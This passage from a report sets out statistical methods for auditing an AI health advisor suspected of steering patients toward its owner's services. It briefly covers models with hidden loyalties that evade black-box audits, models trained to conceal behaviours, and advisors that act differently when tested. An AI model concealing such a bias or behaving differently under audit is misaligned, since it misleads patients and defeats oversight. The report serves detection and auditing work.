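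The 7.84 is again (1.96 + 0.84)², and *w* is the variance due to chance in the difference between a pair of single answers, about 0.06 here. *v* is the variance in steering's real effect across services. If steering adds 10 percentage points for four of the 20 services and nothing for the others, the average rise is 2 points and *v* is 0.0016.

| Answers per scenario, each condition | Scenarios needed | Answers needed, each condition |
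|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 270 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 50 | 55 | 2,700 |
| 100 | 43 | 4,300 |

Ten answers per scenario is a sensible compromise, because doctors have to check each scenario but extra answers are easy to generate. Using far fewer scenarios with more answers each is risky. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups (here, scenarios) as the usual minimum for this kind of analysis, and tests with fewer groups give too many false alarms. Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that makes its answers vary, because this can change the average answer as well as reduce the noise.

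With 300 scenarios, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 1.4 percentage points in unneeded care. In the uncertain cases, where the advisor might recommend the service half the time, chance variation is larger, so the smallest detectable rise is about 3 points. For the cost of open-ended plans, the smallest detectable rise depends on how much the cost difference between the two conditions varies from patient to patient. If that difference has a standard deviation of $200, the audit could detect an average rise of $30 a plan with 350 scenarios.

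### Looking for the same bias in claims

Apparently nobody has used claims measures to look for steering by an AI advisor. The arithmetic suggests that such a study would probably fail. Suppose low-value care occurs in 5.4% of visits, patients consult the advisor before 10% of visits, and they and their doctors follow 30% of its extra recommendations. A bias of 2 percentage points in the advice then raises low-value care across all visits by

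2 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.06 percentage points

By the same formula, the audit now needs about 2.2 million visits in each group, even if the measure makes no mistakes. If the measure has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99 per visit, the difference in the share of visits flagged shrinks to 0.047 percentage points, and the audit needs about 3.5 million visits in each group.

The assumptions about use and follow-through are guesses, but the experiment at a hospital in Sichuan suggests they are reasonable. Chen and colleagues report 17% take-up and a 16-point rise in testing among users. They also report that the chatbot recommended tests without any caution in about 55% of its replies, which implies that roughly three in ten of those recommendations led to a test. This estimate is crude because some patients would have had the test anyway. Even with a perfect measure, the study would need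 about 780,000 visits per group at 17% use.

Few hospital groups are large enough to supply 3.5 million visits. The 556 US health systems that Ganguli and colleagues scored had an average of 20,931 Medicare patients each. The largest had 379,949, and each of those patients would have to make about nine visits to reach the total. The Sichuan hospital has about 900 outpatient visits a day, so it would need more than ten years.

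Those figures also treat visits as independent, although visits to the same doctor resemble each other. If an auditor compares doctors who use the advisor with doctors who do not, and each doctor has 1,000 visits, the survey formula multiplies the number of visits needed by 11 even when *ρ* is only 0.01. Unrelated trends are another problem. The share of Medicare patients receiving wasteful services fell by 2.7 points between 2014 and 2018, or about 0.06 points a month, so the effect of a steered advisor would be roughly as large as one month of the ordinary trend.

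Claims data would be much more useful if the company randomly assigned each user to either the current advisor or an unbiased version, and told the auditor which visits followed a conversation. The auditor could then exclude the other 90% of visits, which dilute the effect.

| Comparison | Difference to detect | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor's answers | 2 points | 2,340 independent answers |
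| All visits, perfect measure | 0.06 points | 2.2 million visits |
| All visits, realistic measure | 0.047 points | 3.5 million visits |
| Visits after a conversation, perfect measure | 0.6 points | 23,000 visits |
| Visits after a conversation, realistic measure | 0.47 points | 36,000 visits |

### Ways to accuse an honest advisor

An auditor who tests 20 services separately at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the advisor is unbiased. Holm's method, a standard correction, lowers the significance threshold to 0.0025 (0.05 ÷ 20) for the strongest result, then raises it slightly for each subsequent result until one fails. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied this method to a published ranking of nine language models, each tested on about 14,000 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after the correction.

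The correction makes real steering harder to detect in any one service, and 15 scenarios per service are too few for a firm conclusion even without it. The auditor should treat each service's result as a lead and write 60 new scenarios for any service that stands out. If the bias affects those scenarios about equally, the auditor could detect a rise of about 3 points by collecting ten answers to each.

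The competitor's clinic may really be worse. If the auditor uses real names, the advisor may have good reason to prefer the owner's imaging centre, and even to recommend a scan there more readily. A scan with a six-week wait, for example, makes little sense for pain that will probably settle in four. Invented clinics with identical descriptions avoid the problem, but an advisor that knows its owner's clinics by name may not react to invented ones. With real names, the unbiased version provides the correction:

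| Unneeded scans recommended | Owner's centre | Competitor's centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's advisor | 12% | 7% | 5 points |
| Unbiased version | 9% | 7% | 2 points |

The unbiased version was not made to favour the group, so the 2 points probably reflect information available to the model about the two centres. The other 3 points need an explanation.

Model updates can change an advisor's recommendations between two test dates. The original flight study implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time. Maier and colleagues later measured 45% for a model of the same name, and think OpenAI had changed it. An auditor who had tested the model before and after a deal could have mistaken a shift of that size for the deal's effect. Auditors who compare dates therefore need archived versions of the model, and they need to test services outside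 the deal to measure the update's own effect.

Local guidelines can make an advisor look biased next to a version that does not follow them. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 scenarios about differences between the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice. The auditor should run the unbiased version both with and without the group's guidelines. If the excess disappears when both versions have the same guidelines, the guidelines are the cause, and the auditor should then ask why the group chose them. The ownership comparison largely avoids this problem, because the same guidelines apply whichever centre does the scan.

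### Grounds for an inquiry

The auditor should publish the threshold for an inquiry, which means asking the company for documents and an explanation, before testing begins. For this audit, a reasonable threshold would be a rise of at least 2 points in unneeded care when the owner stands to gain. The rise would also have to be statistically significant, be clearly larger than the effect of the irrelevant sentence, and appear again in new scenarios.

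Repeating the test matters because steered advisors may be uncommon. Suppose 10 of 100 advisors are steered. A single test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag eight of them and four or five unsteered ones, so only 64% of its flags would be correct. If the auditor retests the flagged advisors on new scenarios, about 97% of those flagged again will be steered. Repetition does not correct a flaw in the test's design, however. If a competitor's clinic really is worse, for example, the test will produce the same false alarm every time.

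Some results below this threshold are also worth investigating. For example, the advisor might recommend unneeded scans in 9% of answers regardless of who owns the scanner, while the unbiased version does so in 5.4%. The difference could come from steering built into every answer or from over-caution, and an auditor can tell which only from the company's records.

If the auditor finds no difference, they should report how large a bias the test could have missed. With 300 scenarios, a measured difference of zero has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. The advisor could still be slightly biased, or biased on services that nobody tested.

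### What the company must provide

Salvi and colleagues note that auditing such systems is hard without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. The auditor needs agreements about referrals, advertising and ownership, and the bonus terms of the staff who manage the advisor. These documents are the best place to start, because they show which services to test. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside testers rarely uncovered a model's hidden loyalty without knowing whom it favoured, and did not often uncover it even when they knew.

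The auditor can test the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, by deleting a sentence that mentions the group's clinics and running the scenarios again. If the difference between the two owners disappears, that sentence caused it. A bias from training can't be traced to a sentence in the prompt, so the auditor also needs the training examples and the model as it was before the group adapted it.

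Access to the model's internal workings can help too. AuditBench is a set of models that researchers trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to disclose it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an AI investigator found the behaviour in 42% to 44% of cases using ordinary tools, and in 83% to 91% with a tool that shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty (called activation steering, but unrelated to commercial steering). A slight lean towards MRI scans might be harder to find than the distinct behaviours planted in those models.

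Logs of real conversations are the best protection against an advisor that behaves differently when tested. The auditor, not the company, should draw 1,000 conversations at random and remove anything that identifies the patient. The auditor then resends the same questions through the test account, with the same medical history. If the advisor recommended scans to 12% of the real patients but to 6% in the replay, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. An update to the advisor between the two dates might explain it, so the company should record which version gave each answer. Chen and colleagues linked logs to medical records for 956 visits, so such linking is feasible.

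The auditor's financial interests also matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess and that they disclose other financial ties. In this example, the insurer pays for the audit and saves money when the advisor recommends less care. The auditor's fee should therefore not depend on the result, and the scenarios should include enough patients who need the service to show whether the advisor recommends too little care.

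### Grounds for an accusation

Statisticians have studied a similar but grimmer problem, in which a hospital suspects a nurse or doctor of killing patients. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) points out that investigators in these cases have to establish whether there was a crime at all, as well as who committed it. In most murder cases, only the second question is in doubt. According to the Royal Statistical Society, which published the work, suspicion often begins with a surprising number of deaths among one person's patients, and it has major concerns about using such evidence in criminal investigations. A surprising number of scans is even weaker evidence, because scans have many more innocent explanations than deaths do.

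The data company Integra Med Analytics used billing statistics to accuse Baylor Scott & White Health, a Dallas hospital group, of billing Medicare with inflated codes. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Fifth Circuit False Claims Act Ruling Intact*, $61.8 million was at stake. A US federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in May 2020, and the Supreme Court declined to review it. The appeals court accepted that statistics can be reliable signs of fraud, but it also required "particular details of a fraudulent scheme" (quoted in American Hospital Association, 2020). It saw an obvious innocent explanation, that Baylor was "simply ahead of the healthcare industry" in following Medicare's coding guidance (quoted in RevCycleIntelligence).

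The hospital group could likewise argue that its advisor follows the latest guidelines on scans. That could justify a high rate of scans, but it would be a weak defence of a rate that changes with who owns the scanner. If the difference persists in the retest and does not appear in the unbiased version, the auditor can fairly say in public that the advisor's recommendations favour its owner. The auditor can make this accusation of steering without proving that anyone intended it.

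An auditor who accuses the company of biasing the advisor on purpose needs evidence of what people there intended or knew, such as an instruction to mention the group's scanners first, a contract that pays for each referral, or an internal test that revealed the bias months before anyone acted on it. Before publishing, the auditor should also give the company a chance to reproduce the result, because a scoring error like the one that turned 96% into 3% could ruin an honest company's reputation.
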